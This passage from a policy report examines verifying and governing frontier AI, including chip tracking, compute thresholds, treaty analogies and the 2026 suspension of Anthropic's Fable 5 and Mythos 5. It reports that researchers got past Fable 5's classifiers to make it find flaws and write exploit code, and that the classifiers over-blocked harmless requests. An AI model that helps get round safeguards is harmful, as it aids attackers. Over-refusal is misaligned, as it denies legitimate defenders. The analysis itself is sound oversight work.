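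Vaynman and Volpe argued that states accepted such intrusive inspections because nuclear technology has narrow uses. A visitor to an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal its nuclear industry's secrets, but it raised no wider security concern and saw that inspections could reassure Moscow. Both superpowers also wanted to stop other countries getting the bomb, and the IAEA offered those countries help with nuclear energy.

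Factories make dangerous chemicals in enormous amounts for ordinary purposes, so the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot work by counting them. Phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War, is now used to make plastics. The treaty therefore bans any toxic chemical made or kept for a forbidden purpose, but allows the same chemical in types and quantities that suit a peaceful one. Its lists of particular chemicals set out what companies must declare and guide where inspectors look, but the ban also covers unlisted chemicals. Chlorine is not listed because water companies everywhere use it, but a state that drops it on a town still violates the treaty.

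The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals according to their intended purpose, so it also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. But inspectors have to infer that purpose, which is harder than measuring a quantity. The treaty became possible partly because chemical weapons had a narrow military role by the 1990s, so inspections would expose few other military secrets. Chemical companies risked more, and they pressed for limits on the inspections to protect their trade secrets.

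The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germs and toxins for hostile purposes but allows vaccines and research. It has 187 member states and no inspectors. Members are supposed to report annually on their laboratories and disease outbreaks, and a three-person support unit helps manage the reports. The treaty was easy to sign because it required so little proof of compliance. Many governments also doubted the military value of germs in the early 1970s, and the United States had already given up its programme in 1969.

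The Biological Weapons Convention was easy to break. The Soviet Union ran a secret programme from 1973 to 1991 that employed more than 50,000 people. The outside world learned its true size only after scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added verification. Wasil and colleagues give two reasons. American officials said that a cheat could still hide its work at sites it did not have to declare, and there was concern that inspections would expose companies' proprietary information. Together, these objections form the dilemma Coe and Vaynman described, since the proposed inspections were too weak to catch cheating but intrusive enough to reveal secrets.

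Wasil and colleagues concluded that an AI agreement would need robust verification. The Soviet case supports this conclusion, although it does not show that inspectors would have found the programme. An AI treaty could both ban certain purposes outright, such as developing biological weapons, and concentrate inspections on the few things inspectors can count.

### What inspectors could see, count and recall

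AI developers need chips, data centres, algorithms and skilled people to produce a model's weights. An international body's chances of controlling these five things vary widely.

| | Can inspectors see it? | Can they count it? | How easily can others copy it? | Can anyone recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes at the factory, less easily after sale | Yes, one by one | Only in a few advanced factories | Yes, if the authorities can find them |
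| Data centres | Large ones, from satellites | Large ones | Slowly and at great cost | Yes, by cutting the power |
| Weights | No, they are files | No | Almost for free | No |
| Algorithms | Only in publications, or in code that inspectors may read | No | As easily as explaining an idea | No |
| Skilled people | Mostly, through their employers and publications | Roughly | Only through years of training | No, they keep what they know |

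Chips offer the best opportunity for control because so few companies can make them. Inspectors at the factories could enter each new AI chip in a register like the one Belfield proposed.

Nobody registered the AI chips already in use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, without naming the owners, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. In a separate project, Epoch identified the facilities that house about 15% of the total, though it looked only for large ones.

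Model weights are the hardest to control once they leave the developer. A company can guard them, but Scher (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, 2026) thinks companies' security is unlikely to stop a well-resourced state from stealing them. Running a trained model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Control is therefore much more feasible before training ends than afterwards.

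People can share algorithms in conversation, and developing them does not always take much hardware. Scher cites an earlier study that found about half the innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. No known method could find every group of chips that small. However, the value of some of the most important ideas becomes clear only in large experiments, which are easier to notice.

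Few researchers can advance the frontier of AI. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate, although the number could be a few thousand or many millions depending on who is included. An international body could identify and question most of them. But AI systems already do part of this research, and if they come to do most of it, monitoring researchers will reveal less about what a company or government is developing.

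### How many chips a large training run needs

Suppose that a treaty requires inspections of any training run above 10^26 FLOP. A chip similar to an H100 can carry out about 10^15 operations a second. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data, so assume that it achieves 40% of this speed. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip therefore contributes

10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations,

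and the run needs 10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21), or about 32,000 chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 such chips draw about 10 megawatts (MW), so this run would need 32 MW. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW because their cooling equipment is unusually large. The table repeats the calculation for other limits. The draft agreements that the two researchers compared would prohibit training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

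| Training compute | Chips for 90 days | Power | Satellite detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.3 MW | Unreliable |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 3 MW | Unreliable |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 32 MW | Reliable |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 320 MW | Reliable |

A stricter limit is therefore also harder to verify. Faster chips reduce the number of chips a run needs, and better algorithms reduce the compute it needs, so any threshold becomes outdated. A register of chips would also have to be almost complete. If all the world's AI chips were as fast as the one in this example, 32,000 would be only 0.16% of the 20.2 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing, enough for about 30 such runs at once.

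### Checking hardware

Koopmanschap and Barten divide hardware verification into three tasks. Inspectors must make sure that known data centres follow the rules, that new chips go only to known data centres, and that no large group of existing chips stays hidden. They sorted the measures in eight earlier proposals by these tasks and found that most of the attention had gone to known data centres.

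They consider that task solvable with on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of some declared work to check whether the results match. If doubts remain, the authorities can switch the chips off. This option makes their conclusion almost true by definition, because chips that are switched off cannot be used to break a treaty. But owners want to keep their chips running, and several of the methods that would allow this still need development.

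Tracking new chips also looks feasible to Koopmanschap and Barten, because the authorities could monitor the few factories involved or, in the worst case, halt production. Finding hidden chips is the task most likely to fail. Detection works fairly well for facilities with at least 10,000 H100s or their equivalent but gets worse quickly below that. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips would go unnoticed if its owner actively concealed it.

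If every new chip goes into a monitored facility, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Governments could make that search easier by registering chips now, before they agree on any limit, because each year of unregistered sales adds to the number inspectors would have to find.

The two researchers, who work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, acknowledge several limits to their work. They considered only specialised AI chips and what is technically possible, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty objections that might stop inspections first. They did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what should happen after a violation. The 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller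 sites.

### Checking research

Controlling chips alone would not stop progress, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware. Scher therefore asked how governments could verify a ban on certain AI research, and listed 28 mechanisms. Eight concern secret projects, 12 concern organisations that have declared themselves, five concern the use of declared chips, and three are meant to keep dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. Scher says that five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense.

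Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to discover secret projects. This fits the history of the Soviet biological programme, whose scale became known through defectors. Governments could offer whistleblowers money and asylum for their families. The US financial regulator already pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

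In declared organisations, he would rely mainly on automated checks. An AI system could read a company's code and report to inspectors only whether it contained forbidden research. This would ease the secrecy dilemma, but the inspectors would have to know that the system had read all the code and that nobody had tampered with it. Inspectors could also be based at the organisation they watch, as the US nuclear regulator's resident inspectors have been at power plants since 1978.

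Inspectors could also examine the methods used for training runs in large monitored data centres. A group that had developed a new algorithm in secret could not then use it openly on the biggest clusters. Testing finished models gives weaker evidence because nobody can yet establish the limits of what a model can do, though an unexplained jump in ability would justify an investigation.

Secret data centres are the greatest difficulty here too, especially if AI systems learn to do research without human experts. Several mechanisms are not ready for use, and Scher was uncertain how well countries could verify a research ban. He also warned that governments could misuse the measures for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate science. He did not try to decide which research a treaty should forbid, though this would determine how much harmless work inspectors had to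 examine. His employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours halting the development of superintelligence, and he based the analysis on a draft treaty that he helped write.

### How far the comparison with uranium holds

Many proposals for an AI agency take the IAEA as their model, with chips in place of uranium. The comparison holds best for hardware. Enriched uranium and advanced chips both come from a small number of costly, specialised plants. Inspectors can count both, a meaningful amount of either takes time to accumulate, and authorities can physically remove it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, for example, Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia.

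Nuclear inspectors can detect diverted uranium because it is missing from the store, but a chip used for forbidden training stays in its rack. An inspector who only counted chips would therefore find nothing wrong. Safeguards for AI would have to record what chips do as well as where they are, which would be more intrusive than counting them.

Enrichment also gives nuclear inspectors a physical clue to uranium's intended use. Most power reactors use uranium with up to about 5% uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference in a sample. Chips carry no comparable sign of their use. Banks, hospitals, film studios and weapons designers use the same chips, often in the same building, so an AI inspector would be exposed to many more secrets than an inspector at an enrichment plant. The amount of compute in a training run is only a rough substitute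 for the degree of enrichment, because a large model may be harmless and a smaller one dangerous.

The comparison with nuclear material fails for model weights because they can be copied. Stealing 25 kg of uranium leaves the owner with 25 kg less, whereas someone who copies a model leaves the original in place and can make a thousand more copies. No later inspection can establish that every copy has been deleted. An agency modelled on the IAEA could therefore supervise the development of dangerous models much better than it could contain them afterwards, so it would have to do most of its work before and during training.

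## Sharing the benefits of AI without spreading its dangers

Many developing countries want an international AI body to give them access to the best models as well as protection from dangerous ones, and a body could offer this access as a reward for joining. But a model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. The body therefore faces an access dilemma, because sharing the model widely helps both groups, while withholding it breaks the body's promise to its members.

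### Three conditions behind the dilemma

Ho and colleagues argued that an international body would struggle to share advanced AI without spreading its dangers if the most powerful systems are general-purpose, dual-use and easy to spread. The problem arises only if all three conditions hold. If models were specialised, the body could share a medical model and withhold a hacking model. It could give a harmless general-purpose model to anyone. If a dangerous model stayed with its recipients, the body would only have to choose them well.

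The most powerful systems are clearly general-purpose. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners who defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards on Mythos 5. However, Ho and colleagues wrote about the most powerful systems, which may not be the most useful ones for a particular country. A weaker and safer model may be enough for translation or for helping teachers.

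The same release shows that a developer can partly separate good uses from bad ones. Fable 5 relies on classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers they classify as dangerous. Since looking for a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it, Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. This hinders legitimate users, especially defenders. The company also expects that somebody will eventually find a way to get a wide range of dangerous requests past the safeguards.

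Capabilities spread even when nobody steals a model. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years. In June Anthropic repeated a task that had led the US government to restrict Fable 5, and found that several weaker models could also do it, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series of open-weight models. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted the government to lift the restriction. It also claimed that Mythos 5 was still better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

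The dilemma is therefore hardest to resolve while a model is new. Once other developers have caught up, withholding the model does little to stop attackers and still deprives members of its benefits.

### The nuclear bargain and the fuel bank

Governments have faced a similar dilemma with nuclear technology. In his 1953 Atoms for Peace speech to the UN, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international agency to share nuclear material for peaceful uses. That agency, the IAEA, began work in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and Article 4 recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) notes that this technology can include plants for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium. A state can therefore get close to building a bomb without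 breaking the treaty.

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their export rules. According to Deccan Herald's *Autonomy Imperative*, each refusal to supply India eventually pushed it to develop the technology itself.

The offer of peaceful technology may also have mattered less than the usual account of the treaty suggests. H-Diplo/ISSF (2015), a forum for historians of diplomacy, discussed research showing that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to stop other countries getting the bomb. If pressure from the superpowers accounted for much of the treaty's success, an AI body should not expect to achieve as much by promising access alone.

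The IAEA's fuel bank is a more limited form of sharing. Since 2019 the agency has kept 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to run a large power reactor for about three years. Donors including the United States, the EU and the investor Warren Buffett provided $150 million. A state can buy from the bank at the market price if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it cannot get fuel elsewhere. The state must have a full safeguards agreement, with no unresolved questions about diversion, and may not enrich the fuel further without the agency's consent.

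The nuclear fuel bank supplies fuel without supplying the means to make it, and it protects countries that obey the rules from being cut off by a supplier for political reasons. An AI body could similarly run a model on its own computers and answer members' requests without handing over the weights. But a reserve model would soon become outdated, unlike uranium, which keeps for decades. The body would need a steady supply of new models, and the developers' home governments could block that supply.

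### Whether civilian nuclear aid spread weapons

The strongest evidence that peaceful nuclear help can spread weapons comes from *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009), which used statistical tests and case studies to examine more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the likelihood.

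A plausible explanation is that trained people and equipment make a later weapons programme cheaper. The link could also exist partly because a government that already wants a bomb has reason to seek civilian help. Aid from an international body may carry the same risk. Miller cites a 2014 study by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow that linked the IAEA's technical aid on nuclear fuel to a higher chance that the recipient pursued or acquired weapons.

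In the main reply, Miller tested whether countries with nuclear power were more likely to start weapons programmes. Between 1954 and 2000, countries with a working power reactor had a 0.17% chance of starting one in any given year, compared with 0.25% for other countries. Counting reactors under construction reverses the result, with 0.51% for countries with reactors and 0.20% for the rest. Both comparisons depend on very few cases. Only one country started a programme in the 592 country-years with a working reactor, and only four did in the 780 country-years that include construction. Miller then ran nine statistical models, most of which controlled for influences such as wealth and industrial capacity, and found no clear link.

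He argued that nuclear power also holds countries back from pursuing nuclear weapons. Reactors and foreign contracts give intelligence agencies more to watch, and a country that depends on imported fuel and equipment has more to lose from sanctions. Of the countries that pursued nuclear weapons from 1954 on, only Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan had begun a nuclear energy programme first.

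Miller's and Fuhrmann's findings can both be correct, because Miller studied power reactors and Fuhrmann studied aid. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a reactor. They could gain knowledge without depending on foreign fuel or attracting the scrutiny that a power station brings. Together, the findings suggest that the form of help matters a great deal. An AI service that the provider can monitor and switch off has some of the restraining effects of imported reactor fuel, but handing over weights or teaching people how to train a frontier model has none.

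### What each form of access allows

Structured access means letting people use a model through a controlled service without giving them its weights. A company can offer this service to the public or only to users it has vetted. Other arrangements give outsiders access to the weights, under varying degrees of control.

| Form of access | What recipients can do | What a provider can withdraw | Main weakness |
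|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Send requests and build products on the answers | All further use, immediately | Recipients depend on the provider and its government |
| Vetted users | Use a model with fewer safeguards for approved work | All further use, user by user | Someone has to decide whom to trust |
| Secure research site | Study the weights under supervision | Entry to the site, but not what researchers have learned | It serves very few people |
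| Weights held by a joint body | Run and adapt the model under shared rules | New versions; the body can also exclude a member | One theft ends control over the model |
| Open weights | Run and adapt the model, and remove its safeguards | Nothing | Nobody can stop misuse |

A hosted service gives the provider the most control, though users can still train an imitation on its answers. It also gives the provider access to users' data. For Fable 5, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A foreign ministry might not want an American company to store its requests for that long.

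If a joint body held the model's weights, no single company could switch off its members' access, but the body would still need a data centre in some country. A data centre in the United States would have to obey American export rules, and one elsewhere would need an American licence to receive any American model those rules covered. Members would also have to agree on who may use the model and for what, and any member's spies might try to copy it.

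### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Governments learned in June 2026 how quickly a hosted service can disappear. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic released two new models, the company received a US government directive to stop all foreign nationals from using them. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. It reportedly had 90 minutes to respond (Key, 2026, *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*).

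Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use Anthropic's models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Both accounts can be true, because the letter could name a risk without giving evidence for it.

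Anthropic traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Deccan Herald wrote that a Chinese group had reportedly found the bypass, but Anthropic's account is more reliable on this point because it reviewed the report with Amazon and the government. Anthropic called the work routine defence that many other models could do. The case illustrates the access dilemma because the government feared the same activity that Anthropic defended.

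The models came back in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Available to the public | Available to selected partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | The government approves access for a group of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government withdraws the controls | The government withdraws the controls; talks on further partners continue |
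| 1 July | Back for users worldwide | Anthropic announces that access is restored |

The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 operated or defended critical American infrastructure. The letter of 26 June kept the controls in place for everyone the administration had not explicitly approved, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government withdrew the controls four days later, 18 days after imposing them, but Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to other American and foreign partners. Foreign defenders therefore waited longer than American ones, although attackers can target the same software in any country.

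Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised the US government earlier access to new models, rapid warnings about misuse and computing power for joint research. These arrangements did not include other governments.

The legal basis of the order was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) pointed out that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department had advised that using software remotely was not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026) warned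 that until Congress acts, the government can suspend American developers' main products with little notice.

### Relying on another country's model

The suspension did little damage, partly because Fable 5 had been available for only a few days. A country whose hospitals or tax office had spent a year building their systems around the model would have been in serious trouble. Good relations with Washington would not have helped, since the order treated allies and adversaries alike. Indian organisations had received early access to Mythos only that month and were evaluating it for cybersecurity, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate*.

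A contract with a company is not enough to guarantee an international body access to the company's models. The body would also need a promise from the company's home government, with agreed grounds for suspension, a notice period and a neutral party to examine the evidence. Governments are unlikely to give up the right to act immediately in an emergency, but they might agree to justify their actions afterwards. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale for rating ways round a model's safeguards. Each technique would be rated on how much new capability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily it could be turned into an attack and how easily others could discover it. Such a scale could help governments agree on which findings justify cutting off access to a model.

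A body would also have to verify its users' identities before a crisis, since Anthropic could not do so in time. A service that had verified the organisations using it could suspend one without cutting off the others.

Countries can also protect themselves by using several models, as Dong-Ilbo's *Who controls access to AI?* (2026) advised South Korea to do. If each of two suppliers has a 10% chance of cutting a country off in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of losing both that year is 1%. If both suppliers answer to the same government, it could be close to 10%. This is a realistic concern, because in June Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported. The South Korean newspaper also advised the country to make itself indispensable, as the Netherlands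 has done with its chipmaking machines.

Building a national frontier model is much harder. The United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, China produced 35, and European laboratories produced only a handful, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited by Respublica. Experts told Financial Express that India would need tens of billions of dollars to close the gap in computing power. Most countries cannot afford this, so they will remain dependent on models built elsewhere. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposed a transatlantic forum to deal with such conflicts. The forum might help European governments but would leave out India and nearly all developing countries.

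### Proposals to share models, computing power and money

Ho and colleagues argued that companies might serve poorer countries badly because their models may not suit local languages and values, their prices may be too high, and they may refuse the deeper access that some socially useful projects need. The Frontier AI Collaborative could respond by copying Gavi's advance market commitments, in which donors promise to buy a vaccine if a company develops it. For instance, it could promise to pay for a model that passes agreed tests in Hausa or Quechua. Companies would then have a reason to serve speakers of those languages without having to release a more dangerous model.

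Other proposals would share the means of using AI. At a summit in India in February 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres called for a global fund of $3 billion to build skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. Even if the fund spent everything on chips at an assumed $30,000 each, it could buy only 100,000, or about 0.5% of the estimated world total of frontier AI chips. It could pay for a great deal of training and everyday use, but it would be too small to make its recipients competitors at the frontier or to spread much danger.

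Sharing money spreads the least danger. Under a windfall clause, which researchers at Oxford proposed in 2020, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The promise costs them little now because such profits may never come. Companies are therefore easier to persuade, but a poor country could wait a long time for the first payment. Money also would not replace access to defensive tools if the companies refused to sell them.

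### Power, connections and open-weight models

Many people cannot use even a free model. The ITU estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, and that only about 23% of people in low-income countries used the internet. Nearly 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. These figures support Ho and colleagues' doubts about how much access alone would help.

Experiments suggest that a model can help if people get support to use it. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, secondary school pupils who used a chatbot after school for six weeks, in computer rooms with teachers to guide them, improved their English more than a control group. In an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, an AI adviser made no difference on average. Owners who were already successful did better with it, while those who were struggling did worse.

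The objection is strongest for the poorest countries. Many people in India lack good internet connections, but the country is also the second-largest market for Anthropic's models, with 5.8% of Claude.ai use. For Indian banks and software companies, the greater risk is that a foreign government will cut off their access to AI. A body with limited money would therefore do better to pay for internet connections and teachers in some countries and secure reliable access to AI in others.

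Open-weight models already meet much of the ordinary need for AI. A university can adapt one to a local language, a clinic can run a small one without an internet connection, and no government can withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded. If Anthropic's tests were right, open-weight models could even do some of the work that led the US government to suspend Fable 5. An international body could help countries use these models without waiting for an agreement with a frontier developer.

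Users of open-weight models still need computers to run them, and developers may stop publishing new ones. Attackers can use the same models, so countries that rely on old or badly maintained software also need strong tools to find its flaws first. Until open-weight models match the newest frontier models, those tools will come from a few companies and the governments that control them. An international body could do the most good by arranging vetted access to the tools for defenders in these countries during that period, before attackers everywhere have the same capabilities.

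## Deciding which AI systems and risks a body covers

A body that tries to prevent harm from AI has to decide which systems its rules cover, which risks it should reduce, and whether it deals with military as well as civilian uses. A narrow answer to one of these questions can exclude cases that the other two answers would cover. For example, a body that covered every frontier model and every kind of cyberattack, but only civilian uses, could not examine a hacking tool that a defence ministry had built from one of those models.

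A remit that is too wide overloads the body. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that defines AI as any computer system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action. They concede that this may be too broad and that a final text should exclude obviously safe software such as spellcheckers. The definition does little harm in their draft because other articles narrow the restrictions, mainly to large amounts of computing and to research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification. But if a body had to evaluate everything such a definition covers, and one thorough evaluation took six people 11 weeks, ten frontier models would take about 13 years of staff time and 1,000 commercial products about 1,300 years. The body would probably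 check each product too briefly to notice the few dangerous ones.

A body with too narrow a remit can miss dangerous systems. Scher and colleagues cite training figures of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 FLOP for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both models were close to the frontier in 2025, and anyone could download their weights. A body that covered only models above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold used in EU law, would have had no authority over either.

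### A narrow or a broad set of risks

In 2023 Ho and colleagues argued that a rule-making body should concentrate on advanced systems that pose significant global risks. National regulation alone cannot protect a country if a model built abroad helps somebody attack its power grid. But a biased hiring program mostly harms applicants in the country where employers use it, and that country's courts can deal with the employers. Governments also disagree about what counts as discrimination and how much protection workers deserve, so each added subject gives them more to argue about before they can agree.

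The UN General Assembly nevertheless chose a broad remit. Its scientific panel assesses the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, and the Global Dialogue has seven listed subjects:

- safe and trustworthy systems
- gaps in countries' capacity
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects
- the compatibility of national rules
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
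- open-source software, data and models

Discrimination comes under human rights, and jobs come under economic effects. The Dialogue meets for at most two days a year, and part of that time goes to presenting the panel's report. The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting must consult governments on which areas to prioritise.

Supporters of a broad remit reply that discrimination and job losses affect people now, while catastrophes are still largely forecasts. Tucker and colleagues made a similar complaint about the UN panel's attention to frontier AI. A broad remit also gives more countries a reason to join. Most countries build no frontier models, so a body that only polices those models offers them safety but not the help with development that the Group of 77 has asked for.

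A narrow definition of catastrophe can also exclude very large harms. *California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier AI, concerns catastrophic risks. According to the National Law Review, a single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, to qualify. Suppose a biased hiring program costs two million applicants $1,000 each in lost wages. The losses total $2 billion, but they involve no injuries or property damage and don't result from a single incident.

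Vague wording also causes problems. The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites the criticism that this term leaves it largely to private companies to define the risks. If an international body's mandate were similarly vague, each developer might define its own product as safe.

The right breadth depends on what the body does. A panel that only writes reports can cover labour and discrimination, though this takes more of its authors' time. The case for a narrow remit is much stronger for inspectors, because every extra risk gives them a reason to demand more secrets from companies and governments. Developing countries could get help through a separate programme with its own money, although rich states might then pay for the inspectors and neglect the programme.

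### Military and civilian uses

The UN panel's restriction to civilian AI became firmer as governments negotiated. An early draft of the UN General Assembly resolution mentioned the non-military domain only in describing the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital policy. The next draft stated that the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI and does not touch military uses. The July 2025 draft went further by limiting the activities of the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI, and the final resolution kept this wording.

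A separate UN General Assembly resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, concerns the effects of military AI on peace and security and "does not cover" civilian AI. The two resolutions cover different uses of AI, but a general-purpose model can fall under both. The panel is allowed to assess how well a commercial model finds software flaws, but not what happens when an army uses the same model to attack an enemy's network.

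The Call for Control, as published by the President of Finland, does not mention military use. It says that states must develop and use AI in line with international law, which includes the law of war, but it does not say whether the proposed institution's remit covers armed forces.

| Text | Systems | Risks | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolution on the panel and the Dialogue | AI in general | Opportunities, risks and impacts of every kind | Civilian only |
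| UN resolution on military AI | AI in general | Effects on international peace and security | Military only |
| Call for Control | Frontier models | Serious risks to safety and security | Not specified |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Training runs above set limits, large groups of chips, and certain research whatever its scale | The creation of superintelligence | Both |

A military exemption in a binding treaty would also let governments evade it by moving a forbidden training run to the defence ministry. The draft by Scher and colleagues would prevent this by applying its limits to states as well as to everyone under their jurisdiction. Armed forces would resist such a rule. They might more readily accept a body that checked how much compute a military data centre used for training but had no authority over how soldiers used the finished model, leaving battlefield uses to other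 agreements.

### Compute limits in force and in draft

A body needs a threshold to decide which systems it covers. Most existing rules use training compute, because developers can estimate it before they start. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the developer of such a model must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's law starts at 10^26 FLOP. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes that this figure includes compute that developers later use for fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) and other changes. A 2023 US executive order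 also used 10^26 FLOP as its reporting threshold, but President Trump revoked it. Governments in the EU, the United States and Britain rely on the compute figures that developers report and have no independent technical means of checking them.

The limits drafted by Scher and colleagues are far lower, because they want to stop progress towards superintelligence and not just supervise it.

| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
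|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with advance reporting, approved methods and the written consent of American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No reporting or approval |
| Owning a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

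Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need roughly a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, but two years to reach 10^24. A small laboratory could therefore do modest work unsupervised but would struggle to carry out a prohibited run. The treaty would limit further training separately because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models have public weights, so a treaty could not stop people using them, but it could restrict major improvements. The treaty's technical body could also permit larger runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, though the United States or China could veto this.

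Other drafts set very different limits. Of the four that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, two would allow training up to 10^27 FLOP but require a licence from 10^25 upwards. The highest ban threshold is thus a thousand times the lowest. The drafts differ partly because their drafters would accept different levels of risk, and partly because nobody knows how much compute a catastrophically dangerous model would take.

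Arms control treaties have used fixed numbers because they leave less room for argument than words. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A compute threshold is different because better methods can get more capability out of the same amount of compute, while a 150-kiloton explosion does the same damage regardless of how the bomb was designed.

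### How a fixed compute limit ages

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training limits work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the limit stay harmless. Better algorithms and data make both conditions less likely to hold, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability.

If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 ÷ *r*^*t* after *t* years. With a threefold fall each year, the amount after three years is

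10^26 ÷ 3^3 = 10^26 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

With a sixfold fall, it is 10^26 ÷ 216, or about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The table also gives the number of H100-like chips, as in the earlier calculation, needed for a 90-day run.

| Fall in compute each year | Needed after three years | Chips for 90 days | Time until a 10^25 limit misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
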